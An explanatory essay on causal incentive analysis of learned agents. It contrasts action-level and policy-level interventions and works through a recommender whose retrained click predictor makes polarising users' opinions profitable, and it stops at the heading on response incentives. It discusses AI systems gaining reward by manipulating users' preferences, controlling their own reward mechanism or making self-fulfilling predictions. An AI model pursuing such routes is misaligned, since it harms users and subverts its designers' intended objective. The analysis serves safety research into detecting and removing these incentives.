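# Action-level and policy-level interventions in the incentive analysis of learned agents

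## What is an incentive in a causal diagram, and where do interventions come in?

Incentive analysis is a method for predicting what a goal-directed system will do from the causal structure of its task. An analyst draws the relevant parts of the task as nodes, adds an arrow wherever one part directly affects another, and marks what the system chooses and what it is scored on. The analyst then works out which routes to a high score the best possible choice would use. For example, a chess player usually has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, whether the player is a person or a program. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain how one can predict an agent's behaviour, imperfectly, "without knowing its implementation details". The paper assumes only that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. The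 rest of the prediction depends on the environment, so the analyst has to model the right one, since an altitude that is safe for a helicopter may not be safe for an aeroplane.

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make good choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to identify what a machine-learning system would benefit from observing or controlling. Its examples are a classifier of job applications, whose makers may not want it to use the applicants' ethnicity, and a reinforcement learning agent (one that learns by trial and error from a reward signal), which should not take control of its own reward mechanism. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to state the problem of training an AI system to report its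 beliefs honestly.

An incentive in this sense is a property of the task. It exists when there is utility to gain through some variable, but a system can also affect a variable without an incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses content recommenders that could perform well by making their users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their tastes. A designer who removes the gain from doing so removes the incentive, but the recommender may still shift preferences as a side effect. Removing the incentive therefore makes the system safe only if the preferences are robust to unintended influence.

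### The diagram and the model behind it

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the formalism with a small example. A gardener decides whether to run a sprinkler (S). The grass (G) is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler runs and 0.1 if it does not. The gardener's utility (U) is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise. The graph is a single chain, S → G → U.

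The chain is a causal influence diagram, a graph of arrows without cycles and with three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before acting. The gardener observes nothing, so no arrow enters S.

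Each node in the diagram gets a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of chance in the model. In the garden, G equals S unless the noise term flips it, which happens with probability 0.1. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this a structural causal influence model. Unlike in an ordinary structural causal model, the decision node has no function until an agent supplies one.

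The function the agent supplies is its policy, usually written π. It takes what the agent observes, plus a noise term that lets the agent randomise, and returns an action. The expected utility of a policy, E_π[U], is the average utility when the agent follows it. If there are several utility nodes, U is their sum. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility. For the gardener, "always on" has an expected utility of 0.9, "always off" 0.1, and tossing a fair coin 0.5, so "always on" is optimal.

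Choosing a policy π fills the only gap in the model M. The result, M_π, is an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions have their usual meaning. Until a policy is chosen, a question such as "how would the grass do if the seed were different?" has no definite answer, because the answer depends on what the gardener does.

### Interventions

Suppose the gardener tosses the coin. A neighbour who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler was on with probability 0.9. If the neighbour instead lays healthy turf overnight, the state of the grass gives no information about the sprinkler, and the probability stays at 0.5. Laying the turf is an intervention, written do(G = healthy). In general, do(X = x) replaces the function that determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

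A soft intervention also replaces the function that determines X, but with another function of the same causes instead of a constant. For example, sowing a variety of grass that is healthy exactly when the sprinkler runs is a soft intervention on G. G still depends on the sprinkler, but noise can no longer flip the result.

The potential response X_d is the value that X would take under do(D = d), where D is the decision and all the noise terms keep their actual values. For example, G_off is the state this particular lawn would be in today had the sprinkler stayed off. When no chain of arrows leads from D to X, the decision cannot affect X, so X_d equals X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which changes attendance but cannot change which students are ill.

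We work with functions and noise terms because probabilities alone do not determine potential responses. In the model above, every lawn that is healthy with the sprinkler on would be unhealthy with it off. Suppose instead that one lawn in ten thrives regardless, one in ten fails regardless, and the other eight follow the sprinkler. Every experiment on the sprinkler would give the same frequencies of healthy lawns as before, 0.9 with it on and 0.1 with it off. Yet one in nine of the lawns that are healthy with the sprinkler on would also have been healthy with it off. No experiment on S and G can distinguish the two models, so anyone who uses potential responses is relying on assumptions about the functions.

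The standard incentive definitions (value of information, value of control, response incentive and instrumental control incentive) each compare what happens with and without a hypothetical change of this general kind, but they do not all use the same change.

### The recommender

The example that will recur is a system that recommends posts. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues ask how to build one that shows people what interests them without using polarising content to make their clicks easier to predict. The graph has five nodes:

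- H, the user's opinion before seeing any posts
- M, a user model, which holds an estimate of H
- D, the decision: which posts to show
- O, the user's opinion after seeing the posts
- U, the reward

Two designs share these nodes. The reward is the number of real clicks in design A, and the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user in design B. The arrows differ in only two places.

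| Arrow | What it stands for | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H → M | The model estimates the user's initial opinion | yes | yes |
| M → D | The recommender sees the estimate before choosing | yes | yes |
| H → O | Earlier opinions carry over into later ones | yes | yes |
| D → O | Posts shift opinions | yes | yes |
| D → U | The reward depends on which posts appear | yes | yes |
| O → U | Real clicks depend on the opinion the posts have produced | yes | no |
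| M → U | Predicted clicks depend on the estimate of the user | no | yes |

The tools from the garden example also apply here. The intervention do(D = apolitical) shows the user apolitical posts regardless of what the policy would have picked. Replacing the function for O with one that ignores D is a soft intervention, which models a user whose opinion the posts don't affect. O_apolitical is the opinion the user would hold after seeing apolitical posts. Nesting this notation gives U_{O_d}, the reward for the posts actually shown if the user's opinion were the one that posts d would have produced. Changing d therefore affects this reward only through the user's opinion.

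Design A contains the route D → O → U, which a recommender could exploit. For instance, a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions may raise the click rate. In design B no arrow leaves O, so U_{O_d} equals U however the posts affect the user's opinion, and whatever functions we write into the diagram. The main attraction of graphs is that an analyst who knows the arrows but none of the numbers can sometimes rule an incentive out. It is harder to show that a system has one. A diagram "admits" an incentive when at least one model with those arrows has it, which doesn't establish whether the actual system has it or how strong it is. The analyst must also have drawn the arrows correctly.

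Everitt and colleagues require the model in design B to predict what the original user would click, without accounting for how earlier posts have changed the user's opinion. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later objected in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that the diagram does not show whether a given system meets this requirement.

### Learned agents and the parts fitted to them

A recommender gets its policy from training, so it is unclear whether the agent is the policy alone or also includes the training process. Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different consequences. An existing thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. Its designers would probably have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with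 its design process passes. The same is true of most reinforcement learning systems. The finished policy is frozen and would not respond if its actions began to have other consequences, but a new round of training would produce a different policy. "Learned agent" here therefore means a policy together with the training process that produced it. Friedl and colleagues build the same idea into their formal definition of an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies.

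Training rarely shapes only the policy. As Kenton and colleagues point out, engineers commonly build a click predictor like the one in design B from past user data. If the recommender has been running for a while, those data record how people clicked after seeing posts that it chose. The function of U in design B is the rule that predicts the number of clicks from an estimate of the user and a set of posts, so this function is then partly a product of the recommender's own earlier behaviour.

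Actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, has a similar dependence. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose actions. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic does well when its prediction for the action taken matches the reward that follows. Predictions for actions the actor never takes go untested, so an actor that chose differently would tend to produce a critic that is accurate about different actions. People adapt too, like the adversary that Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, who behaves more cautiously on learning that the agent has better information. A user model, a critic or an overseer that has adapted to the agent's policy in this way is a fitted variable.

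An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot show this, because all its functions are given except the policy, which is chosen. Within M_π, forcing a single action and replacing the whole policy both change the function of D and no other function. The same decision node can also represent either a single action or a whole rule of behaviour. Everitt and colleagues restrict their 2021 analysis to a single decision, but they include among its uses the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over many steps. The difference matters little as long as nothing in the system is fitted to the policy.

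Design B shows why the choice of intervention matters. Suppose that the recommender shows one user a provocative post, against its usual practice. The click predictor stays the same, and any change in the user's opinion has no effect on the reward. Now suppose instead that the recommender had shown such posts to everybody for a year, and that the engineers had trained the click predictor on that year's records. The predictor would have learned from people whose opinions those posts had changed, and it might predict a different number of clicks for the same post. The recommender acts differently in both cases, but only in the second does the click predictor depend on how it acts. *Discovering Agents* represents this kind of dependence by adding nodes for the functions themselves, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions made before agents settle on their policies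 from those made after. Any claim about a learned agent's incentives must likewise specify what changes and what stays fixed when we suppose that the agent acts differently.

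## How does changing one action differ from replacing the policy?

A mechanised diagram is an influence diagram with added nodes for the functions that determine its variables. With these nodes, one can trace effects that replacing the policy has but changing a single action does not.

### Drawing the mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues introduce mechanised diagrams using the example of a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary diagram is D → X → U. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3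 if it chooses left.

To mechanise this diagram, the analyst gives every variable one more direct cause, its mechanism, written with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, and Ũ determines where the cheese tends to lie. To find dependence between mechanisms, the analyst changes one, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether another changes. If the probability that the cheese lies on the right falls to 0.1, and the mouse knows this, it will go left instead, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Ice that usually sent the mouse the wrong way would also reverse its policy, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. No arrow enters X̃ or Ũ, because neither the ice nor the cheese adapts to the mouse.

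Causal models usually omit arrows between mechanisms because they assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in flat countries as in mountainous ones. Agents break this assumption because they choose policies to suit the rest of the system. Models trained on an agent's behaviour also break it.

In design B of the recommender, Ũ is the click predictor. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from Õ to Ũ because engineers who train the predictor on past user data would get a different predictor if posts affected opinions differently. They also draw an arrow from Ũ to D̃ because training suits the policy to the predictor. But the user data also depend on which posts the recommender showed, so the diagram needs another arrow, from D̃ to Ũ. The policy and the predictor then form a loop, D̃ → Ũ → D̃. Mechanised diagrams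 allow loops between mechanisms, though not between ordinary variables. A loop can have no solution, one solution or several. Kenton and colleagues assume exactly one when they define interventions, but the recommender violates this assumption.

*Causal games*, the multi-agent version of influence diagrams, allow fewer arrows between mechanisms. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, these arrows end only at policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) likewise has no arrows from other mechanisms to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. To include a retrained predictor in such a game, an analyst has to draw it as a second agent, whose decision is how to predict and whose utility is its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues treat the critic in actor-critic learning this way.

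### Interventions before and after agents choose

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes pre-policy from post-policy interventions. For a pre-policy intervention, one alters the game and then works out which policies rational agents would choose in it. For a post-policy intervention, one works out their policies in the original game and then alters it, so the agents cannot respond to the change. Pre-policy interventions act on mechanisms, so their effects can travel along the arrows between mechanisms. Post-policy interventions act on the ordinary variables, which Kenton and colleagues call "object-level".

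Both papers on causal games work through a hiring problem that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went, then decides whether to hire. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium (a set of policies in which each is best given the others), no worker goes to university, and the firm hires every worker who didn't go but would reject any who did. The worker's expected utility is then 5.

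Suppose a lottery replaces the worker's policy and sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the firm chose its policy without knowing about the lottery, it rejects the graduates. They lose 1.5 on average and gain nothing, while the other half still get 5, so the average is 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery when it chooses, it sees that a degree no longer indicates temperament. It then gains 0.5 on average by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility rises to 4.25. The worker's behaviour is identical in the two cases, so the whole difference of 2.5 comes from the firm's adaptation.

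*Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out that whether an intervention is pre-policy or post-policy depends on what information the agents have when they choose their policies, not on the order of moves within the game. Mishra and colleagues extend the framework to interventions that are visible to only some agents, with pre-policy interventions (visible to all) and post-policy interventions (visible to none) as the two extremes. In one of their examples, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, would each normally betray the other and serve two years. A designer changes the rules so that both go free if neither betrays the other, but tells only Alice, so Bob still betrays her. If Alice now stays silent half of the time, their combined sentence averages 4.5 years instead of 4, even though the designer only added a reward.

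### One episode or every episode

A trained system is not told about interventions in advance, so "before the agent chooses its policy" needs a different reading. Kenton and colleagues imagine that the mouse faces the same grid many times and can adapt only to what happened in earlier episodes. An intervention on a mechanism is then a change that holds in every episode, so the mouse can learn from it. An object-level intervention is a change in a single episode after learning has converged. If someone makes the left the more likely side for the cheese in one such episode, the mouse goes right as usual and finds the cheese with probability 0.3. If the left is the more likely side in every episode, the mouse learns to go left and finds the cheese with probability 0.7.

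Kenton and colleagues also show how a single mechanism node can represent a sequence of episodes. They start with two rounds of a simple learning problem. In each round, a learner picks an option and receives a reward, and its second policy depends on what happened in the first round. They then remove the first round's action and reward from the diagram and merge the two policies into one node. Observing this node means observing the later policy, but intervening on it sets both policies. The loop between the recommender's policy and its click predictor likewise compresses a history in which engineers retrain each part on the results of the other. Drawing this history as a loop assumes that the retraining process converges.

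Suppose each episode of the recommender is one user's feed. An action-level intervention changes a single feed, while a policy-level intervention changes every feed and lets the engineers refit the predictor. In reality, the one user's record would also enter the logs, but the action-level intervention excludes this by definition. One record in a million barely changes the predictor, but the predictor is then applied to a million other users, so the small effects this excludes can add up.

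In a footnote, Kenton and colleagues describe an object-level intervention in a second way, as an intervention on the variable's mechanism that can affect only the variable itself. Forcing a polarising feed on one user is like installing the policy "always polarising" while letting the change pass along D̃ → D and blocking it along D̃ → Ũ. The set of possible policies must include one that produces the forced action. On this view, replacing the policy makes the same change but lets its effects spread along both paths.

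### Splitting the effect of a new policy

Write J(q; r) for the expected utility when the agent acts by policy q while every fitted variable remains as it would be if fitted to policy r. An agent that has long followed r gets J(r; r). If it switches to q and everything adapts, it gets J(q; q). The difference splits into two parts:

J(q; q) − J(r; r) = [J(q; r) − J(r; r)] + [J(q; q) − J(q; r)]

The first bracket is the direct term, the average effect of many action-level interventions, each replacing the action r would have taken in one episode with the action q would take. The second bracket is the refitting term, the additional change once the fitted variables have adapted to q.

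The same construction appears in the study of *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they are about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. They define the expected loss of one model on the data that would result from using a different model, which is J with loss in place of utility. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split a new model's loss into its loss on current data and the change in loss that results when the model shifts the data. They call lowering the first "learning" and lowering the second "steering". *Performative Power* (2022) extends the distinction from prediction losses to objectives in general, including a recommender's.

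To put numbers on design B, suppose that users click on calm posts at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary users click on polarising posts at a rate of 0.3, and polarised users at 0.9. If a share q of the posts in every feed is polarising, a fraction q/2 of the users become polarised. The predictor estimates one click rate for each kind of post from the logs. Assume too that the logs always contain a few exploratory polarising posts, enough for an estimate but too few to change opinions. If the engineers fit the predictor to logs from a policy with share r, then r/2 of the users in those logs are polarised. The predicted click rate for polarising posts is therefore 0.3(1 − r/2) + 0.9(r/2) = 0.3 + 0.3r, and

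J(q; r) = 0.5(1 − q) + q(0.3 + 0.3r)

| Policy in use | Predictor fitted to "always calm" | Predictor fitted to "always polarising" |
|---|---|---|
| Always calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always polarising | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Switching from "always calm" to "always polarising" lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.3 if the predictor stays the same, so the direct term is −0.2. Half of the users become polarised, and their real clicks raise the average to 0.6, but the old predictor does not count these clicks. Once the engineers refit it, the reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the refitting term is +0.3 and the switch gains 0.1 overall. Polarising posts therefore reduce the recommender's reward in an analysis of single actions but increase it in an analysis of policies.

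Whether the switch raises reward also depends on its size. Moving from "always calm" to a share q changes reward by −0.2q directly and by +0.3q² through refitting. The total is positive only when q exceeds two thirds, so smaller moves lose reward even after refitting. At q = 0.1, for example, the two terms are −0.02 and +0.003.

The split also depends on the order of the two steps. We could instead refit the predictor first, while the recommender still shows calm posts, and then change the policy. Based on the table, refitting would then contribute nothing and the policy change would contribute the whole 0.1. Putting the direct term first is the natural choice here, because an action-level intervention takes place in a system already fitted to the current policy.

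### Stable policies and policy-level optima

A policy r is *stable* if no other policy does better while the fitted variables stay fitted to r, that is, if J(r; r) ≥ J(q; r) for every q. A policy-level optimum is a policy with the highest J(q; q). A polarising post earns 0.3 + 0.3r when the predictor is fitted to r, and a calm one earns 0.5, so polarising posts earn more only if r is above two thirds. "Always calm" and "always polarising" are therefore both stable. At exactly two thirds, both kinds of post earn 0.5 and every policy does equally well, so this mixture is also stable, though any small error in the predictor would destabilise it. These three policies are the solutions of the loop between D̃ and Ũ. Only "always polarising", with a reward of 0.6, is the policy-level optimum.

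The engineers of the calm recommender would have trouble noticing this. They can confirm from their current logs that no other policy would earn more from the current predictor. But as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, data gathered under one model generally give no information about how another would perform once deployed. They compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

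Game theory has a close parallel in the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the performative optimum as an equilibrium of this kind. Mishra and colleagues give an example where one of the leader's two actions is better than the other whatever the follower does. In the ordinary equilibrium, the leader plays the better action and gets a payoff of 2. If the leader publicly commits to the worse action, the follower responds differently and the leader gets 3. They model this commitment as an intervention on the leader's policy. Switching the leader's action after the follower had settled on a policy would only have lowered the leader's payoff.

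The recommender's optimum is stable, but not every optimum is. Perdomo and colleagues consider a forecaster who predicts a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If the initial bias and the strength of the shift are both 0.2, the only stable forecast is 75 percent for the more likely side, and the coin then lands on that side 75 percent of the time. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 83 percent, although the coin then lands on that side only 77 percent of the time. Overstating the odds makes the forecast less accurate but the coin easier to predict. The 83 percent forecast isn't stable, because a forecaster who took the coin's new behaviour as given would lower the forecast to 77 percent.

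*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, without assumptions limiting how strongly the environment responds, there may be no stable deterministic policy. For example, suppose users tired of polarising posts, so that the click rate on them fell from 0.6 when they were rare to 0.3 when feeds contained nothing else. "Always calm" would then make polarising posts attractive, and "always polarising" would make calm ones attractive, so neither extreme would be stable. Still, according to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in that field settled for stable policies, although the ultimate goal was the optimum.

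### When the two levels agree

The refitting term is zero for every pair of policies if no other mechanism depends on the policy. In the mechanised diagram, the only arrow leaving D̃ is then the one into D. J(q; r) doesn't vary with r, so a policy that is best given the fitted variables is best overall, and the stable policies are exactly the policy-level optima. Perdomo and colleagues make the corresponding point about predictive models whose deployment doesn't change the data. The refitting term can also be zero when a fitted variable depends on the policy, as long as that dependence doesn't affect utility.

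Design A, which rewards real clicks, meets the condition. Suppose one user gets an all-polarising feed instead of a calm one, and any change of opinion happens early. The user becomes polarised with probability one half, so the expected click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If everybody gets the polarising feed, the average also rises by 0.1. The two levels agree, but both favour polarising posts, so agreement doesn't show that a design is harmless. Engineers could also make the levels agree in design B by fitting the predictor only once, to data from before the recommender existed. The predicted click rate for polarising posts would then stay at 0.3, and "always calm" would be best on both levels.

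### What changes, and what may adapt

We can classify the interventions behind the standard incentive definitions by what they intervene on and what may adapt afterwards, which could be nothing, the agent's policy, or other fitted parts too. Labeling an intervention "pre-policy" does not specify which parts of a learned system adapt, because engineers can retrain a policy without retraining the click predictor.

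A soft intervention on O can stop posts from affecting anyone's opinion. If we apply it to the "always polarising" recommender, with a predictor already fitted to that recommender, all users are ordinary and their actual click rate on polarising posts is 0.3.

| What may adapt | Predicted click rate for polarising posts | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | (stays "always polarising") | 0.6 |
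| The policy | 0.6 | Always polarising | 0.6 |
| The policy and the predictor | 0.3 | Always calm | 0.5 |

If the engineers retrain only the policy, the recommender keeps showing polarising posts because the old predictor still favours them. To stop this, they would also have to refit the predictor.

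## Which intervention do value of information and value of control use?

Value of information and value of control each compare the highest expected utility an agent can reach in its task with the highest it can reach after one change to the task. In Carey's example, a player scores 1 for guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise, so no policy has an expected utility above 0.5. If the player can look at the coin before guessing, the best expected utility rises to 1. It also rises to 1 if the player cannot look but can decide how the coin lands. Information about the coin and control of it are therefore each worth 0.5.

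In both cases the player switches to a policy that exploits the change, such as always guessing heads after fixing the coin heads up. Whether anything besides the policy may adapt doesn't matter in the game, because it contains no fitted variables, but it does matter in the recommender.

### Value of information

To find the value of information of a variable X, the analyst adds an arrow from X to the decision, so that the agent observes X before acting. X has value of information if the best policy with the arrow beats the best policy without it. The value is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it observes. X must not lie downstream of the decision, because the new arrow would create a loop. The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the idea in 1966. A textbook section, *The Value of Information and Control*, gives the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and decides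 whether to take an umbrella. With the forecast alone, the best policy is worth 77. Knowing the actual weather would raise that to 91, so the information is worth 14.

Everitt and colleagues point out that no other function has to be adapted to the new arrow, because it changes only what the policy may depend on. The definition therefore lets the agent choose a new policy and holds everything else fixed, including any click predictor or critic, even if engineers would in practice retrain it on the better-informed agent's behaviour.

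In design B, H, the user's opinion before seeing any posts, has no value of information. The predicted clicks depend only on the posts and the estimate M, which the recommender already sees, so seeing H as well cannot raise its reward. The graphical criterion gives the same result. It allows X to have value of information only if X could still carry information about a utility that the decision affects, once we know the action and the agent's other observations. H fails this test in design B but passes it in design A, where the initial opinion affects real clicks through the later one.

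Refitting the predictor can change this. Suppose that half of the users with the same estimate support a new cycle lane and click on posts praising it at a rate of 0.8. The other half oppose it and click on those posts at a rate of 0.2. Everyone clicks on other posts at a rate of 0.6, and no post changes anyone's opinion. A predictor fitted to untargeted posts predicts a rate of 0.5 for the cycle-lane posts, so the recommender does best by showing other posts. It earns 0.6 whether or not it sees H. But a recommender that sees H could show the cycle-lane posts only to supporters. If the engineers refit the predictor to the resulting logs, it predicts 0.8 for these posts. The recommender then earns 0.8 on supporters and 0.6 on opponents, or 0.7 on average. The value of information for H is therefore 0 by the definition, but 0.1 if the predictor is also refitted.

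### The formula for value of control

Value of control gives the agent a second thing to choose besides its policy, namely the function that determines X. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define X as having positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

where U_g is the utility after g has replaced the original function for X. This is a soft intervention on X. The maximum on the right runs over policies and functions together, which means that the agent can choose a policy that suits its new control over X. All other functions are the same on both sides. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues states this condition in words: the intervention changes how X depends on its causes "while leaving all other conditional probability distributions intact".

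The intervention is pre-policy for the agent and, in effect, post-fitting for everything else. The agent learns of its control over X in time to adapt, but a predictor, critic or overseer keeps the function it already had. This classification is an interpretation of the formula that neither paper states, and neither definition mentions fitted variables. The partly visible interventions of Mishra and colleagues can express it by treating the click predictor as a second agent and making the change visible to the recommender but not to the predictor.

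In a mechanised diagram, replacing the function for O would be an intervention on Õ, and its effects could reach the predictor along the arrow Õ → Ũ. The formula is defined on the ordinary diagram, which has no such arrow.

### Fixing a value or choosing a function

Value of control is much older than its use in AI safety. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which presented an algorithm for finding the optimal policy directly from a diagram. The algorithm made it easy to ask how the result would change if the problem were different. James Matheson developed the concept in 1990, and decision analysts came to explain it as the most one should pay a wizard to control an uncertain variable optimally. In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (2005), Matheson and Matheson treated both information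 and control as interventions that modify the structure of the original problem.

The wizard could either set the variable X to a particular value or choose how X responds to its causes. Heckerman and Shachter (1995) describe the first kind of intervention, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as an extra variable that either stays idle or sets X to a given value. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, call the worth of the best such setting the "value of do". They reserve "value of control" for the worth of choosing the best function from X's causes to X.

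Their example is a company that sees a forecast of demand before deciding how much stock to hold. The company gains nothing by forcing the forecast to read "highest demand", because the forecast would then carry no information about actual demand. It does gain from choosing how the forecast depends on demand, since it could make the forecast more accurate. With income tax, the value of do is the value of being able to set one's tax bill to zero, and the value of control is the value of choosing how the tax depends on income.

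Fixing a variable's value can even lower the agent's expected utility. *The Value of Information and Control* describes an agent that can check for smoke before deciding whether to call for help. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent must itself decide whether there is smoke, without knowing whether there is a fire, its expected utility falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates fire. If it knows whether there is a fire when it sets the smoke, its expected utility rises to −2.0. The formula from *Agent Incentives* never gives a negative value, because the agent can choose the original function as its g.

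The two measures are equal when X has no causes, as with the coin, or when the causes of X carry no further information about utility once X is known.

Shachter and Heckerman also require the intervention to be direct, meaning that it affects other variables only through X. In their example, taken from a horror story, a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The wish affects his happiness through his son's death as well as through his wealth, so it is not a direct intervention on his wealth. Matheson and Matheson call such directness "purity" and use it to correct how analysts calculate value of control. The condition matters for learned agents because changing every user's opinion before the engineers refit the predictor is not a direct intervention on the opinion of the one user in the diagram. The change also affects the reward for that user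 through the predictor.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues renamed positive value of control "intervention incentive". They avoided "control incentive" because they thought that term should apply only to variables the agent can influence, whereas "intervention" suggests a change from outside the model. The following year, Carey and colleagues objected that the concept still overstated the incentives that shape a policy. For example, a chess program would win if its opponent resigned at once, so by this definition it has an intervention incentive on the resignation, although none of its moves may be able to cause one.

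One of the 2019 paper's examples has the same feature. A question-answering system is rewarded if its answer about the future is correct, so it could gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy. One proposed remedy is to toss a coin for each question. People read the answer only on heads, when the reward is always zero. On tails, the system is scored on accuracy. The state of the world still affects the reward on tails, so the intervention incentive remains, but an unread answer cannot change the world. *Agent Incentives* went back to the older name for this incentive, value of control.

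### The graphical criterion and its proof

Under Shachter's 1986 criterion, a variable X has no value of control unless a directed path leads from X to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues sharpened this criterion in 2019 by first deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the test for value of information. A diagram admits positive value of control for X exactly when a directed path from X to a utility node remains after the deletion.

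In their example, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat to become fit. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The original diagram has a path from the estimate through the recommendation to the user's fitness. But the estimate adds no information beyond the step count, so the arrow from the estimate to the recommendation is removed, leaving no path to fitness. Improving the estimate therefore has no value, but improving the step count can, because the system uses it to infer how active the user is.

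*Agent Incentives* proves that the criterion never wrongly rules out value of control. The proof starts by supposing that no path from X to utility remains. For any new function g for X, some policy that is optimal under g ignores the useless observations. Under that policy, X has no path to utility, so restoring the original function for X leaves expected utility unchanged. The agent could therefore have done just as well without control.

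Both steps depend on the other functions staying fixed. When the proof restores the original function for X, the utility node receives the same inputs as before, but these give the same utility only if the utility function is also the same. A refitted click predictor would be a different function. The switch to a policy that ignores useless observations depends on the same condition. In the cycle-lane example, H is useless as long as the predictor is frozen, but a recommender that ignored H would produce different logs, and the predictor fitted to them would give the recommender a lower reward.

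### Controlling the user's opinion in design B

Now suppose the recommender in design B can choose the function for O, the user's opinion after seeing the posts, and the click rates are those used before the cycle-lane example. Polarised users click on polarising posts three times as often as ordinary users, so the most useful function makes every user polarised. Fixing O at "polarised" therefore works as well here as choosing a function.

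If the predictor was fitted to "always polarising", it predicts a click rate of 0.6 for polarising posts, and the best policy gets a reward of 0.6. With control over opinions, the recommender can raise the users' real click rate on these posts to 0.9. The predictor still predicts 0.6, so the reward doesn't change and the value of control is zero. The same holds for a predictor fitted to "always calm", where the best attainable reward is 0.5 with or without control.

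If the recommender gains control before the engineers refit the predictor, all the users in the logs are polarised. The new predictor learns that these users click on polarising posts at a rate of 0.9. The recommender then shows only polarising posts and earns 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the policy-level optimum without control.

| What may adapt | Best reward without control | Best reward with control | Value of control |
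|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, with the predictor fitted to "always calm" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The policy, with the predictor fitted to "always polarising" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The policy and the predictor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The gain can be larger in practice, because retraining may have settled on "always calm", with a reward of 0.5. Once every user is polarised, the few polarising posts that the recommender shows for exploration get clicks at a rate of 0.9. Polarising posts then get more clicks than calm ones whatever the recommender was showing before, so "always calm" is no longer stable. Retraining would raise the reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

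As written, the formula gives a value of zero. In design B, the function for U takes the posts, the estimate M and a noise term. None of these depends on O under any policy, so E_π[U_g] equals E_π[U] for every policy π and every new function g for O. The two maxima are therefore equal, whatever the click rates are. The graphical criterion gives the same result, since no arrow leaves O.

To get 0.3 instead, g would have to change two functions at once, the one for O and, through the logs, the one for U. The result would match design A, where the reward is real clicks and control of opinions raises the best attainable reward from 0.6 to 0.9. They would match because a predictor refitted to the recommender's own logs is right on average about the posts the recommender shows, so it gives the same reward as the real clicks that design B was meant to replace.

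## Which intervention do response and instrumental control incentives use?

To find a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive, an analyst takes the policies that are optimal in the unchanged task and keeps them fixed while changing something else. In analyses of value of information and value of control, the agent can instead choose a new policy after its task changes. Response incentives concern what an optimal action depends on, while instrumental control incentives concern the variables through which the action affects utility.

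### Response incentives

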